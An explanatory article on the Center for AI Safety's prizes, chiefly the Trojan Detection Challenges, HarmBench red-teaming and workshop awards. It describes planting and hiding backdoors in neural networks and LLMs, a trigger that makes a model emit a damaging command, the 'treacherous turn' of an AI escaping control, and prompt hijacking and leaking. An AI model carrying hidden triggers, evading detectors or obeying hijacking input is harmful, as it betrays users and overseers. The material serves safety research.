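# The Center for AI Safety's research prizes and competitions, including SafeBench

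## Why the Center for AI Safety offers prizes, and what prizes can do

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit in San Francisco that studies the dangers of artificial intelligence and tries to get more researchers to work on them. Its executive director is Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher. Since 2022 CAIS has run or backed a series of contests with cash prizes. Its *Work overview* lists contests under field-building, alongside courses, workshops and free computing time. In a job notice on the effective altruism movement's forum, Oliver Z, who posts there for CAIS, wrote that it wants most machine-learning researchers to know the arguments for risks from AI, and a significant proportion of them to work directly on safety.

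The contests follow a division of the field into four areas that Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues proposed in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). Robustness means building systems that withstand adversaries and unusual situations. Monitoring means detecting malicious use and finding functions that nobody expected a model to have. Alignment means building models that represent human values, which are hard to specify, and pursue them safely. The fourth area is the use of machine learning against wider risks in how people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks. Its subject has stayed much the same, but its name has changed from external safety in an earlier version of the paper to systemic safety by the time of the 2022 contests, and then to safety applications in the Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes* (2024), which announced the SafeBench contest.

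### The case for prizes

Machine-learning researchers tend to work on what they can measure. They usually measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks let groups with quite different methods compare results and build on small gains. In its 2022 call for benchmark ideas, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that "ML Safety lacks good benchmarks". Prizes can help in two ways. CAIS could pay people to invent a measure, as it planned to do in that contest and later did in SafeBench. Or it could set the measure itself and pay whoever scored best, as in its contests on forecasting and on trojans, which are hidden behaviors that someone has planted in a neural network.

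The other argument for prizes is that a small movement can use money to get work from researchers outside it. A commenter on the Center for AI Safety's announcement welcomed the size of the prizes because they might lead to serious work by people outside the effective altruism community. The commenter wrote that earlier prizes had drawn little such work, but that they had generally been too small for anyone to expect it. This is one person's impression, and the commenter gave no figures.

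A prize can fail to attract researchers because its expected value is too low. A team that estimates its chance of winning a $50,000 prize at one in ten can expect $5,000 on average, before paying for computing and dividing the rest among its members. Few people with a good job in machine learning would change subject for that, but a student might, and so might someone who cares more about the credit than the money.

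### Prizes and grants

An inducement prize is a reward that a funder announces in advance for reaching a stated goal, such as the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight. A recognition prize, such as a Nobel, rewards good work already done and influences later work mainly by drawing attention to a person or a subject. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that reviewed the literature on prizes for the foundation Open Philanthropy, contrasted inducement prizes with grants, where the funder picks the recipients beforehand and pays for their effort whatever the result. CAIS has offered both inducement and recognition prizes, and its awards for workshop papers fall between the two. Authors could submit research they would have done anyway, but they knew about the money before the deadline and could write something extra to win it.

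Unlike a grant, an inducement prize leaves entrants to cover the cost of failed work, which is much of its appeal to funders. In *Notes on how prizes may fail* (2022), Peter Wildeford agreed that finished work is easier to judge than a proposal, but he saw several problems for entrants. The prize is often too small to justify the attempt. Even when the expected winnings are large enough, people cannot sensibly gamble with their personal finances, and many lack the money to support themselves until the award. Funders also think they have explained what they want when they have not, so a good entry can lose for reasons the entrant could not have foreseen. Wildeford suggested larger prizes, payments at milestones, many small awards for honorable mentions, and start-up money for promising teams, though start-up money would make a prize partly a grant.

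A commenter on Wildeford's notes estimated the hidden labor in a contest in which Open Philanthropy asked for ideas about new causes to fund. The commenter counted 143 entries and guessed that each took 27 hours to write and 1.4 hours to judge, for a total of about two years of full-time work. Others replied that this was a reasonable amount of work for so many separate perspectives. That depends on what the entrants would otherwise have done with the time, which nobody in the exchange knew.

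A badly specified goal also does more damage under a prize than under a grant. A grant holder who discovers halfway that the question was wrong can talk to the funder and change course, but a contestant who changes course may lose. Challenge Works (2026), an organization that designs and runs prizes, summarized a paper by the economists Galasso, Mitchell and Virag that models a funder who can write some features of a good solution into the rules but not others, such as usability. Contestants then have good reason to neglect whatever the rules leave out. The economists' remedy is to let winners keep their patents, so that the market pays for the features the rules omit. This remedy would work poorly in safety research, because researchers seldom have a product to sell. The nearest equivalent is the reputation they gain when other people take up their work.

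Murray and colleagues found the same difficulty when they studied the Auto X Prize for efficient cars, a case in Rethink Priorities' review. Miles per gallon is a natural score for gasoline engines but is awkward to apply to hydrogen fuel cells, so a careless rule can favor one technology over another. One reader of Wildeford's notes concluded that contest criteria should be as vague as possible. Machine-learning contests cannot easily follow that advice because their leaderboards rank entries by numerical score.

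### Evidence that prizes change research

Good evidence on whether prizes cause innovation is scarce. Rethink Priorities found only one study that tried to establish a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation itself. Challenge Works has run more than a hundred prizes and has no obvious motive to understate the case for them. In July 2026 it still described the evidence as emerging, and the evidence on whether innovations would have happened anyway as especially thin.

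The study that Rethink Priorities found is about farm machinery. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) matches the Royal Agricultural Society of England's records from 1839 to 1939, with 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards, to British patents. The society published its list of prizes a year before each show, and its engineers tested the machines, often on working farms. Between 1856 and 1872, it rotated its prizes among three classes of equipment on a fixed cycle. This cycle is unlikely to have matched the natural timing of invention, which eases the worry that the society offered prizes in fields that were already booming. Brunt and colleagues found even larger effects of cash prizes and gold medals in those years.

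The measured effects are respectable. Doubling the number of awards brought 33% more entrants, according to Challenge Works, and in one calculation cited by Rethink Priorities, each additional medal was associated with 8% more patents. Medals had a larger effect than money. The cash prize averaged only about a third of the sale price of a single winning machine, but the winner could advertise the society's approval.

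Some of those inventors may have switched from other problems. Brunt and colleagues argued in their working paper that such switching could not explain the increase, but in the abstract of the published article (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) they allowed that it explains part of it. Switching matters a good deal to a government that wants more invention overall, but less to CAIS, which would be glad to see researchers leave other subjects for safety. Rethink Priorities trusted the direction of the effect but doubted that much can be learned about modern prizes from agricultural prizes of that era.

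The 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles organized by the US military's research agency, more closely resembles the CAIS contests. In a 2021 dissertation that Rethink Priorities reviewed, Sigurdson compared participating scientists with similar scientists who had not taken part, more than 1,600 people in all. Participants had 31% more distinct coauthors per year over the following decade, and they published more often with people from other disciplines. So a contest can change how a research community works together, though the coauthor counts don't show whether the research itself was better.

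There is more data on recognition prizes. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) linked 405 prizes to 11,539 topics. They compared each prizewinning topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same pace for the ten years before the award. Ten years after the award, the prizewinning topics had produced 40% more papers and 33% more citations than the matched topics, and had drawn 37% more newcomers. Nearly half of the newcomers were publishing for the first time. In a subsample of topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health, differences in funding did not explain the gap.

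Rethink Priorities relied heavily on this study and described its results as effects of the prizes, but Jin and colleagues call the relationship non-causal. Their caution seems right, because a prize committee may award a prize in a topic that is about to grow for reasons that publication counts do not yet show.

The findings on cash are mixed. In *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, Rethink Priorities found only a weak link across six studies between prize size and the innovation that followed, and it advised funders to invest in prestige before very large sums. That advice rests mostly on prizes of $100,000 or more. In the discussion under the report, one of its authors agreed that money might matter more in smaller, unglamorous contests. The same author thought recognition prizes were best suited to raising general interest in a topic, and less useful when a funder has a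 very specific problem to solve.

Experiments on contest design are small but better controlled. In a trial summarized by Challenge Works, Graff Zivin and Lyons randomly assigned entrants in a software contest to compete for either a single $15,000 prize or the same sum split among the ten best proposals. About a third of the entrants submitted a proposal under each scheme, and average quality was similar. The single prize produced more novel proposals among teams, by about 25%, but made no difference among individuals. Hofstetter and colleagues, whose study is also in the Rethink Priorities review, found that people who had won nothing in a winner-takes-all contest put less effort into the next one.

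Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani analyzed 9,661 software contests and found that extra competitors lower the average effort but raise the chance of one excellent solution. Challenge Works reported that the gain outweighs the loss on highly uncertain problems. Many safety problems are highly uncertain, which is an argument for opening the contests to anyone.

The economic historian Zorina Khan is the best-known skeptic of prizes. In *Prestige and Profit* she matched several thousand awards of the Royal Society of Arts to patent records and found that inventors of commercially valuable things usually patented them and skipped the prizes. If machine learning works the same way, the ablest researchers will keep working on whatever their employers reward, and contests will attract the rest. Rethink Priorities replied that inventors today can have both a patent and a prize. Khan also accepts that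 prizes may help where no market exists for the result, which is plausibly true of much safety research.

### Three tests for the contests

This evidence suggests three questions to ask of each CAIS contest.

- **Did the prize cause the work?** A count of entries cannot settle this, since some entrants would have done the research regardless. Better evidence would be people who had not worked on safety before and who continued afterwards, or a comparison with similar researchers who did not enter.
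- **Did the score measure the aim?** The thing to check is whether the winners solved the problem CAIS cared about or found a cheaper way to score well.
- **Did anyone use the result?** Later papers that build on a winning method would count, as would AI developers who run a winning benchmark on their own models.

A benchmark may be sound and popular even if its developers would have built it without a prize, in which case the money bought publicity at most.

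### The 2022 program and the collapse of FTX

In 2022 CAIS offered up to $1.375 million across five contests. The ML Safety Newsletter advertised $100,000 for papers at a workshop on machine-learning safety, $50,000 for detecting trojans, $625,000 for forecasting world events with machine learning, $100,000 for models that recognize morally ambiguous situations, and $500,000 for a benchmark contest. CAIS then published the call for ideas for the benchmark contest. It committed to awarding only $100,000 of the benchmark money, and the rest depended on the quality of the entries. A separate CAIS bounty, described in *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials*, paid for public explanations of AI safety.

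The benchmark contest depended on a single donor, the FTX Future Fund, which was the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The money came through the fund's regranting program, which let people outside the fund recommend grants. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Oliver Z later confirmed on the forum that the contest had lost its funding in the collapse, and CAIS cancelled it. The contest had been due to take submissions until August 2023, so anyone who had already started a proposal could no longer win a prize for it.

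Other contests had different funders. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,433,000 to CAIS for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness, and prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS 2022, the machine-learning conference that hosted the trojan challenge.

The bankruptcy affected CAIS again a year later. On October 25, 2023, FTX asked the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware for a subpoena, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The motion put FTX's 2022 transfers to CAIS at $6.5 million or more and sought details of the payments and any contracts. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* gave the same figure but attributed the gift to FTX's founder. That is more than four times the total for the 2022 prize program, so most of it cannot have been prize money.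 The motion requested information and did not in itself establish that CAIS had done anything wrong or owed anything back.

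## The Trojan Detection Challenge, 2022 and 2023

The Trojan Detection Challenge was a competition to find trojans in neural networks, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2022 with image classifiers and in 2023 with language models. The 2022 entrants did far better than existing detectors. Nobody completed the main task in 2023, although the leading scores looked respectable.

### Trojans and AUROC

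Suppose a network is trained to classify handwritten digits. An attacker takes some of the training images, adds a small black-and-white patch in one corner and labels them all as 8, whatever digit they show. The trained network still classifies ordinary images correctly, so its owner has no reason to suspect anything. But when the patch appears on an image of a 3, the network classifies it as an 8. The patch is called the trigger, and 8 is the target label. An attacker can also upload a network that already contains a trojan to a model-sharing site. The challenge imitated this second situation.

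The organizers also worried about a longer-term risk, the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it has enough power to escape human control. On the contest's website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), they called trojans the closest modern analogue to it. The analogy is loose because a person plants a trojan deliberately, while a treacherous turn could arise without anyone planting it. But in both cases, the defender has to find a behavior that ordinary testing does not bring out.

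A trojan detector takes a whole network as input and gives it a suspicion score. The organizers graded detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random trojaned network gets a higher score than a random clean one. For example, if a detector gives two trojaned networks scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean networks 0.6 and 0.1, the trojaned network scores higher in three of the four possible trojaned-clean pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

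### Who ran the contests and who paid

University researchers, including CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, ran the 2022 contest. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, the paper on the results, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) thanked Open Philanthropy for the prize fund and did not mention CAIS in their acknowledgments. Hendrycks listed Berkeley as his affiliation, and he had coauthors from Illinois, Stanford and Washington. But the ML Safety Newsletter called the challenge "our competition", and Open Philanthropy's grant to CAIS covered prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS in 2022. The prize money therefore probably passed through CAIS.

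The Center for AI Safety (2023) wrote that it "helped host" the second contest, but it is less clear who paid. In August 2023, co-organizer Mantas Mazeika explained to entrants why prize money could not reach some countries, mentioning the difficulty of sending it there from US nonprofits. This is consistent with CAIS being the payer but does not establish it.

### The 2022 contest

The first round had four tracks. For the detection track, the organizers trained 3,000 networks, half of them with trojans, and gave entrants 1,000 labeled networks to learn from. They made the trojans hard to find by starting from a clean network and changing it as little as possible. Entrants had to rank unlabeled networks by how likely they were to contain a trojan.

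Every network in the next two tracks contained a trojan. In target label prediction, entrants had to work out which answer the trigger forced. In trigger synthesis, they had to mark the position and shape of the trigger patch. Their score was intersection over union, which is the area shared by the guess and the true patch divided by the total area the two cover.

In the evasive trojans track, entrants instead planted trojans in 200 small digit-recognition networks and tried to hide them from three detectors. Each trojan had to work more than 97% of the time. An entry's score was the highest AUROC any detector achieved against it, so lower was better.

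In the final round, entrants had to find trojans that the organizers had built with a method from the evasive track. The organizers had published a plan to use the first-place method, but they used the second-place one, from NJUST, and gave no reason in the paper. As a result, Di Tang, who had won the evasive track, had to find trojans built with another entrant's method.

Mazeika and colleagues report that 193 teams joined and 70 of them made a total of 1,210 submissions. The table gives the top three teams on each track and the best score from the organizers' baselines, which were mostly well-known methods.

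| Track and measure | First | Second | Third | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (AUROC) | Exness, 99.98% | QCRI, 99.96% | HRI, 99.5% | 73.7% |
| Target label (accuracy) | HRI, 98.6% | PurdueRutgers, 96.2% | Exness, 95.5% | 55.7% |
| Trigger location (overlap) | HRI, 28.4% | PurdueRutgers, 28.1% | Exness, 11.1% | 6.6% |
| Evasive trojans (highest AUROC, lower is better) | Di Tang, 49.3% | NJUST, 52.6% | HRI, 54.2% | 73.9% |
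| Final round (AUROC) | Di Tang, 100% | IUB, 100% | Exness, 99.7% | 60.3% |

According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Prizes* (2022), first place was worth $10,000 in the detection track, $5,000 in each of the other first-round tracks and $3,000 in the final. Prizes for placing totaled $45,500 of the $50,000 pool. There were also $500 awards, including one for the best method that used fewer than 50 training networks. On this scale, HRI's four placings were worth $13,000, the most of any team, before its members divided the money. Winners had to give the organizers their code and models before receiving their prizes. The organizers do not seem to have published a record of the payments.

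Some of these teams might have done similar work without the prize. Government researchers had started a trojan-detection competition called TrojAI in 2019, and PurdueRutgers built its entries from two published detectors. The evasive track more likely led to new work, because it posed a problem that the organizers described as entirely new.

### Offense and defense

In the final round, which lasted about four days, two teams perfectly separated the networks containing NJUST's trojans from the clean ones. The best of three existing detectors reached only 60.3% on these trojans, and the other two were no better than chance. A researcher who tested only those three might have concluded that the trojans were almost undetectable. Trojans that escape existing detectors may still be easy to catch with a new one.

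Parts of the successful methods were also simple. Exness computed summary statistics of the parameters in each layer of a network and fitted a simple prediction model to them. IUB ran a classifier directly on the parameters. Mazeika and colleagues had not expected this to work, since a network has far more parameters than an image has pixels. They suggested that it may be hard to plant a trojan without leaving a large mark on the parameters, which would help defenders.

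These good results may not extend far beyond the competition. Entrants in the detection track could learn what this particular kind of tampering looks like from 1,000 labeled networks, which the same people had made in the same way as the test set. A company that downloads one model from the internet has no such examples. The networks were small image classifiers, and those in the final round only classified digits. Most winning entries used different methods for different kinds of network. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the TrojAI leaderboard, warns that its scores indicate a detector's performance only on the specific dataset.

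The order of play also favored the defenders. Attackers in the evasive track worked against three detectors, and defenders could then respond to a fixed attack with new detectors, which no attacker got to try to evade. Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown in theory that, in simple cases, an attacker can build practically undetectable trojans. The contest cannot rule these out, because no entrant tried to build them.

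Locating the trigger remained difficult even under these favorable conditions. HRI's overlap of 28.4% was more than four times the baseline, but a typical guess still only partly covered the patch.

### The flaw in the evasive track's score

The organizers admitted a mistake in scoring the evasive trojans. They had rewarded entrants for pushing a detector's AUROC as low as possible, but the AUROC for a perfectly hidden trojan would be 50%.

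A detector with an AUROC of 20% on an attacker's networks ranks the clean network above the trojaned one in 80% of pairs. A defender who noticed this could reverse the scores and get an AUROC of 80%. The contest nevertheless treated 20% as a better result for the attacker than 50%. The organizers could have avoided this by counting either the AUROC or 100% minus the AUROC, whichever was larger.

The flaw probably had only a modest effect on the results. Only the highest of the three AUROCs counted, so an entrant gained nothing by driving one detector's AUROC far below the others. Two of the three detectors applied fixed tests, and entrants had reason to push only those two below 50%. The organizers trained the third on the submitted networks, and the winning methods reduced it to chance, which the organizers believed nobody had done before. After allowing for the flaw, Mazeika and colleagues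 found that all the winning methods still beat the baseline trojans.

The rules already banned the use of other clear loopholes, such as counters left over from training that happened to differ between clean and trojaned files, and asked entrants to report any more they found.

### The 2023 contest: triggers in language models

The second challenge moved to language models, where a trigger is a piece of text. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which an innocent sentence about investing part of one's income made the model produce a damaging computer command. The command would take effect if a victim were using the model to operate a computer and ran its output automatically.

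The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in each model, ten for each of 100 target outputs. Entrants received the list of outputs, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's parameters from before and after the tampering. They had to find the triggers for the other 80 outputs. One subtrack used a 1.4-billion-parameter version of the open model Pythia and the other a 6.9-billion-parameter version, so that teams with less computing power could take part.

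In the 2023 task, entrants already knew that the model contained trojans and what the trojans did, and they had to recover the exact words that triggered them. The closest equivalent in the 2022 contest was trigger location, the task on which entrants had done worst.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the two measures that decided the ranking. Both use BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short runs of words two texts share.

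- Recall compares a team's guesses with the planted triggers. For each planted trigger, the scorer takes the guess that resembles it most and records the BLEU score. The recall for one target output is the average over its ten triggers, and the overall recall is the average over all the outputs.
- REASR (reverse-engineered attack success rate) ignores the planted triggers. The scorer feeds each guess to the model and uses BLEU to compare what comes out with the target output.

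The final score was the average of REASR and recall, so a team with a REASR of 0.98 and a recall of 0.16 would get (0.98 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.57. Random guessing gets almost the same recall, because short texts share some words by accident. Maloyan and colleagues put the recall of randomly sampled sentences of a similar kind at 0.14 to 0.17, and Straznickas and colleagues put it at about 0.14 to 0.16. The winning entry had a recall of 0.167 and a REASR of 0.987. The organizers' three baseline methods had recalls of 0.105 to 0.131, which is worse than guessing.

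Nearly all of the leading teams' advantage came from REASR. They could make the model produce every target output, but they did it with their own text instead of the planted triggers. Straznickas and colleagues, who won the subtrack for the smaller model, wrote that nobody found the intended trojans. Most entrants had a REASR close to 1, so small differences decided the order at the top, and some of these had little to do with detection. Straznickas and colleagues lost two or three points of REASR to a numerical precision problem in their software. Maloyan and colleagues described a filtering step that discarded near-duplicate guesses to suit the scoring rule.

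An average was a poor choice here because a team could make up for failing at the intended task by succeeding at an easier one. Reporting recall as the improvement over random guessing would have helped, since a team at 0.16 would then have scored about zero. REASR still measured how easily an outsider can force a given output from a model, but that is a question about attacks rather than trojan detection.

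The planted triggers were hard to find because many other strings forced the same outputs, often more reliably. Straznickas and colleagues tested whether small changes to a planted trigger could make it work better. In the smaller model from the contest's test phase, only about 33% of the planted triggers were already the best among their close variants, compared with 5.5% in the practice model. The organizers had evidently improved the planting between the two phases, but a search for the most effective text would still move away from most of the true triggers.

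Real defenders would have a harder time because they would not usually know the list of bad outputs, have any sample triggers or hold a copy of the model from before the tampering. But Straznickas and colleagues thought it was probably much easier to tell whether a model had a trojan than to recover the trigger. The 2023 contest did not test detection, so its result does not contradict the near-perfect detection scores of 2022.

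### Prizes and winners in 2023

CodaLab, which hosted both contests, lists a $30,000 reward on the page for each of the four 2023 subtracks. This was probably the total for all four, because CodaLab also lists $50,000 on each of its 2022 pages, and that was the whole pool for that year.

Many entrants could not receive any of the money. About a month after the contest opened, Mazeika (2023) announced in *TDC 2023 Update* that the organizers could not send prizes or computing grants to nine countries. These included Russia, as well as China and India, which both have many machine-learning researchers. People living in the nine countries could still win coauthorship of the summary paper and an invitation to speak at the workshop.

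The Center for AI Safety counted more than 125 teams and 3,400 submissions. CodaLab lists 188 participants for trojan detection on the smaller model and 121 on the larger one, but many seem to have dropped out. In *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, Suri reported coming ninth of 26 and seventh of 16.

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar came first in trojan detection on the smaller model and second on the larger. Neither they nor Maloyan and colleagues named the first-place teams in the other three subtracks, but Mazeika wrote in December 2023 that the winners were listed on the challenge's website.

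### The red-teaming track and HarmBench

The 2023 contest added a track on red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Entrants had to build an automated method that made Meta's Llama 2, a safety-trained language model, misbehave in 50 specified ways. CodaLab lists 179 participants for the smaller version of Llama 2 and 128 for the larger. Software classifiers judged whether each attempt succeeded, and the organizers then ranked the top ten teams by manual evaluation. Straznickas and colleagues came fourth on the smaller version. They were still working on automated red teaming afterward, which is some evidence that the contest had a lasting effect on what they studied.

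The red-teaming track contributed to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that CAIS hosts. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviors for testing attacks on AI models and defenses against them, and 200 of the behaviors are modeled on existing datasets, including the track's. Mazeika, Hendrycks and three others worked on both HarmBench and the 2022 challenge paper. They might well have built HarmBench without the contest, but the contest gave them material that many teams had already tried out.

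HarmBench compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses. No attack or defense worked in every case, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the permitted length of a model's answer, which earlier papers had not standardized, could change the measured success rate by up to 30%. Several of those papers had graded a method on the measure it was built to optimize.

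### Trojan detection in language models since 2023

Other groups continued the work on trojan detection, which HarmBench does not test. *Competition Report* (2024) covers a contest in which the organizers put backdoors into five safety-trained copies of Llama 2. The NeurIPS 2024 Competition for LLM and Agent Safety had a track on recovering backdoor triggers, and researchers from Illinois, Berkeley and Washington were again among the organizers. VIPL (2025), a Chinese research group, reported that its team Matrix666 won that track. BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for backdoors in language models, later entered CAIS's SafeBench contest.

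This work gives little sign that recovering planted triggers has become easy. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), whose author took part in the 2023 challenge, still describes the best recall as only 0.027 above random sampling. However, that figure is the 2023 result and does not show how a newer method would perform. Mazeika announced in December 2023 that the organizers had released the held-out data and models, with code that produces scores comparable to the official leaderboards, so anyone with a newer method can test it.

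## Paper prizes, the Moral Uncertainty Competition and the forecasting contest

In 2022 CAIS also offered prizes for research papers, explanations of AI risk, judgments about which moral questions people dispute, and forecasts of world events. These were harder to mark than entries in the trojan contests, where the organizers knew the right answers because they had planted the trojans themselves.

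### The workshop awards

The ML Safety Workshop took place at NeurIPS on December 9, 2022. Its organizers believed it was the first workshop at a leading machine-learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. They had $100,000 in prize money, which the ML Safety Newsletter said was split equally between the best papers and papers that discussed how their research related to reducing catastrophic or existential risks from AI.

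*Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*, by the technology company AE Studio, reports more than a hundred accepted papers and ten best-paper awards, so an equal split would have paid $5,000 per winning paper. AE Studio won one of the ten for work on adversarial robustness. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) showed that simple handwritten inputs could make the language model GPT-3 misbehave in two ways. In goal hijacking, the attacker gets the model to drop its assigned task and do something else. In prompt leaking, the attacker gets it to reveal its operator's instructions.

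Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate won another award for "All's Well That Ends Well", as the University of Oxford announced in *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*. The paper is about side effects in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by collecting rewards. If the reward covers only the task, a robot carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for how much the agent changes its surroundings. But moving the box also changes the surroundings, so a crude penalty can teach the robot to stand still. Griffin and colleagues studied specially designed distance measures that prevent side effects while still letting the agent finish its task.

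Both papers dealt with problems that safety researchers already recognized, and their authors might well have written them without the prize. Researchers who built a cost-effectiveness model for CAIS similarly assumed that workshop entrants in general would not do significantly more relevant research while preparing their papers than they would have otherwise. In their model, the benefit came afterward, from a small shift in what participants studied.

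They estimated that benefit at 360 research years for a cost of $110,000. A research year is a year's work on adversarial robustness by an average research scientist, and work in later years counts for less. They estimated 250 research years for a version of the workshop with $75,000 less in prizes. By these estimates, three-quarters of the prize money bought less than a third of the benefit. The inputs were guesses by practitioners, and the modelers admitted that the method was not robust. Still, the result agrees with Rethink Priorities' advice to invest in prestige before large sums.

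### What an x-risk analysis contains

To qualify for the second $50,000, authors had to explain adequately how their work related to existential risk from AI, and to engage with existing arguments for the risk or existing strategies for reducing it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes much more fully what such an explanation should cover. It defines an existential risk, or x-risk, as one that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, and provides a sheet of 15 questions for authors to attach to a paper.

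Much of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering. Hendrycks and Mazeika write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where the multiplication sign means only that the factors interact. The owner of a chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals, build far from towns or give the workers protective clothing, and each reduces a different factor. In AI, alignment research reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness reduces vulnerability.

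The first eight questions on the sheet are about long-term effects. Authors describe how the work is expected to reduce existential risk, which dangers it affects directly, and which contributing factors it affects indirectly, such as the cost of safety features. They describe a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life, or at least be highly beneficial. Then they tick boxes for possible weaknesses, such as findings that rest on strong theoretical assumptions or a method that depends on human reliability.

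The next six questions on the sheet are about whether the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. A model that is better at everything usually gets better safety scores too. More accurate image classifiers, for example, also tend to be better at detecting anomalous images, so a researcher who raises a model's anomaly-detection score may only have built a more capable model, which could be used for harm as well as good. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want researchers to measure both safety and general capabilities. Question 10 asks researchers to name a way their own work could speed up general capabilities or the arrival of existential risks. The last question is a place to note uncertainties.

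One of their filled-in examples is for Neural Cleanse, a method that finds trojans by searching for inputs that could act as triggers. The triggers it recovers don't look like the originals, but they still help to remove the trojan. The same mismatch lowered entrants' scores in the 2023 trojan contest. In the sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that today's trojans may be very different from hidden behavior in advanced AI, and that reliable trojan detection could make armed forces trust AI more and so encourage its use in weapons. They answer the second concern by saying that the incentives to build such weapons would be strong anyway.

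### Does paying for an analysis buy thought or compliance?

When Hendrycks's group introduced the sheets on an online forum, one critic compared them to the safety questionnaires that psychology students complete before running a study. In the critic's experience, most students did what they had wanted to do anyway and adjusted their answers just before the deadline. The critic also argued that, at the sheets' level of abstraction, people can find some way in which almost any AI paper helps with existential risk. Frequent use of the sheets would therefore, in the critic's view, encourage "safetywashing", in which people misleadingly present their work as a contribution to safety.

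A forum user called ThomasW, who worked for Hendrycks, accepted that people would exploit questionnaires but thought they would exploit conversation, blog posts and vagueness more, because a written analysis commits authors to one explanation that they cannot adjust for each audience. Authors whose work is mostly about capabilities have to admit it or make a contorted argument that others can attack. ThomasW would have been a bit worried if every conference used the questionnaires, but much less so if authors had to include one only when they claimed a paper was about safety or wanted safety funding.

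The example sheets partly support both sides. For a theoretical paper on why AI agents might seek power, the answer to question 10 is "N/A", although that question should make authors argue against themselves. For Jiminy Cricket, a set of text games that tests whether agents behave morally, its researchers were more candid. They disclosed that they had sped up some widely used language-model software, which helps capabilities research. They still left the box for capabilities work unticked, arguing that other tools already offered similar speedups. Because they wrote this down, readers can dispute the decision.

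ThomasW's defense works only if somebody reads the analyses and challenges the weak ones. A prize guarantees that judges will read them, and authors at a safety workshop were already claiming to work on safety. But judges can tell whether an analysis is adequate more easily than whether it affected the research, and an author can add a good analysis to a finished paper in a few days. CAIS gave awards to authors who added one as an appendix. Their identities are unclear, but their later papers would be the best evidence of whether writing the analysis changed anything.

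CAIS also ran two $20,000 contests in 2022 for writing aimed at wider audiences. The first asked for short arguments for the importance of AI safety and drew more than 800 entries, many of them taken from existing work. According to CAIS, 29 volunteers made a first selection, and its staff then checked the facts and released roughly the top 10%. CAIS planned to divide the money among these entries, so the average prize would have been about $250. ThomasW wrote that the judges ignored an entry's submitter and forum votes, and that they lacked the data to rank the top 80 or so. The second contest, which ran from August to December, offered up to ten prizes of $2,000 for explainers that a newcomer could understand. One commenter objected that an excellent piece could take more than 100 hours, which works out at less than $20 an hour even for a winner. While the contest was open, Oliver Z wrote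 that CAIS had been awarding prizes throughout and would post the results in January.

### The Moral Uncertainty Competition

The Moral Uncertainty Competition offered $100,000 for models that can tell when a moral question is ambiguous. An AI system that acts in the world will face such questions, and if it recognizes them, it can proceed cautiously or consult a person. The first round was open until May 31, 2023. In the ML Safety Newsletter, CAIS described the measure as "calibrated ethical awareness". A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The short announcement did not give details of the data, the form of the answers or the scoring formula, and it is unclear who won.

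Calibration would matter, for example, if a model estimated the probability that a typical person would call an act wrong, and its operator had set it to consult a human whenever the estimate fell between 20% and 80%.

| Act | What people think | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse steals a patient's painkillers | Nearly all say it is wrong | 97% |
| A driver pulls over for an ambulance | Nearly all say it is fine | 2% |
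| A doctor breaks a confidence to warn a patient's partner | Opinion is split | 55% |
| A son lies to his dying mother to spare her bad news | 60% say it is wrong | 95% |

The model consults a human about the doctor but not about the son, where it is confident even though people are divided. A calibrated model would have put the lie at about 60%. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because most people call the lie wrong and the model would get full marks. AUROC, the ranking measure from the trojan contest, would not reveal it either. Ranking the cases by how close the estimate is to 50% puts both disputed cases above both clear ones, which gives a score of 100%. The operator could catch the fourth case by widening the range to between 4% and 96%, but only after learning how overconfident the model is.

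This example uses disagreement among people as the sign of a hard moral question, which is convenient but not quite right. Philosophers use "moral uncertainty" for the state of someone who doesn't know which moral view is correct. Ten annotators might each be unsure about a case but lean the same way, so the data would show agreement. They might also split because the description was vague, or because half of them assumed that the mother had asked for the truth. A whole society can also agree and be wrong. Still, disagreement is a reasonable guide to when a machine should consult a person, because its operator has good reason to want a say before it does something that many people would object to.

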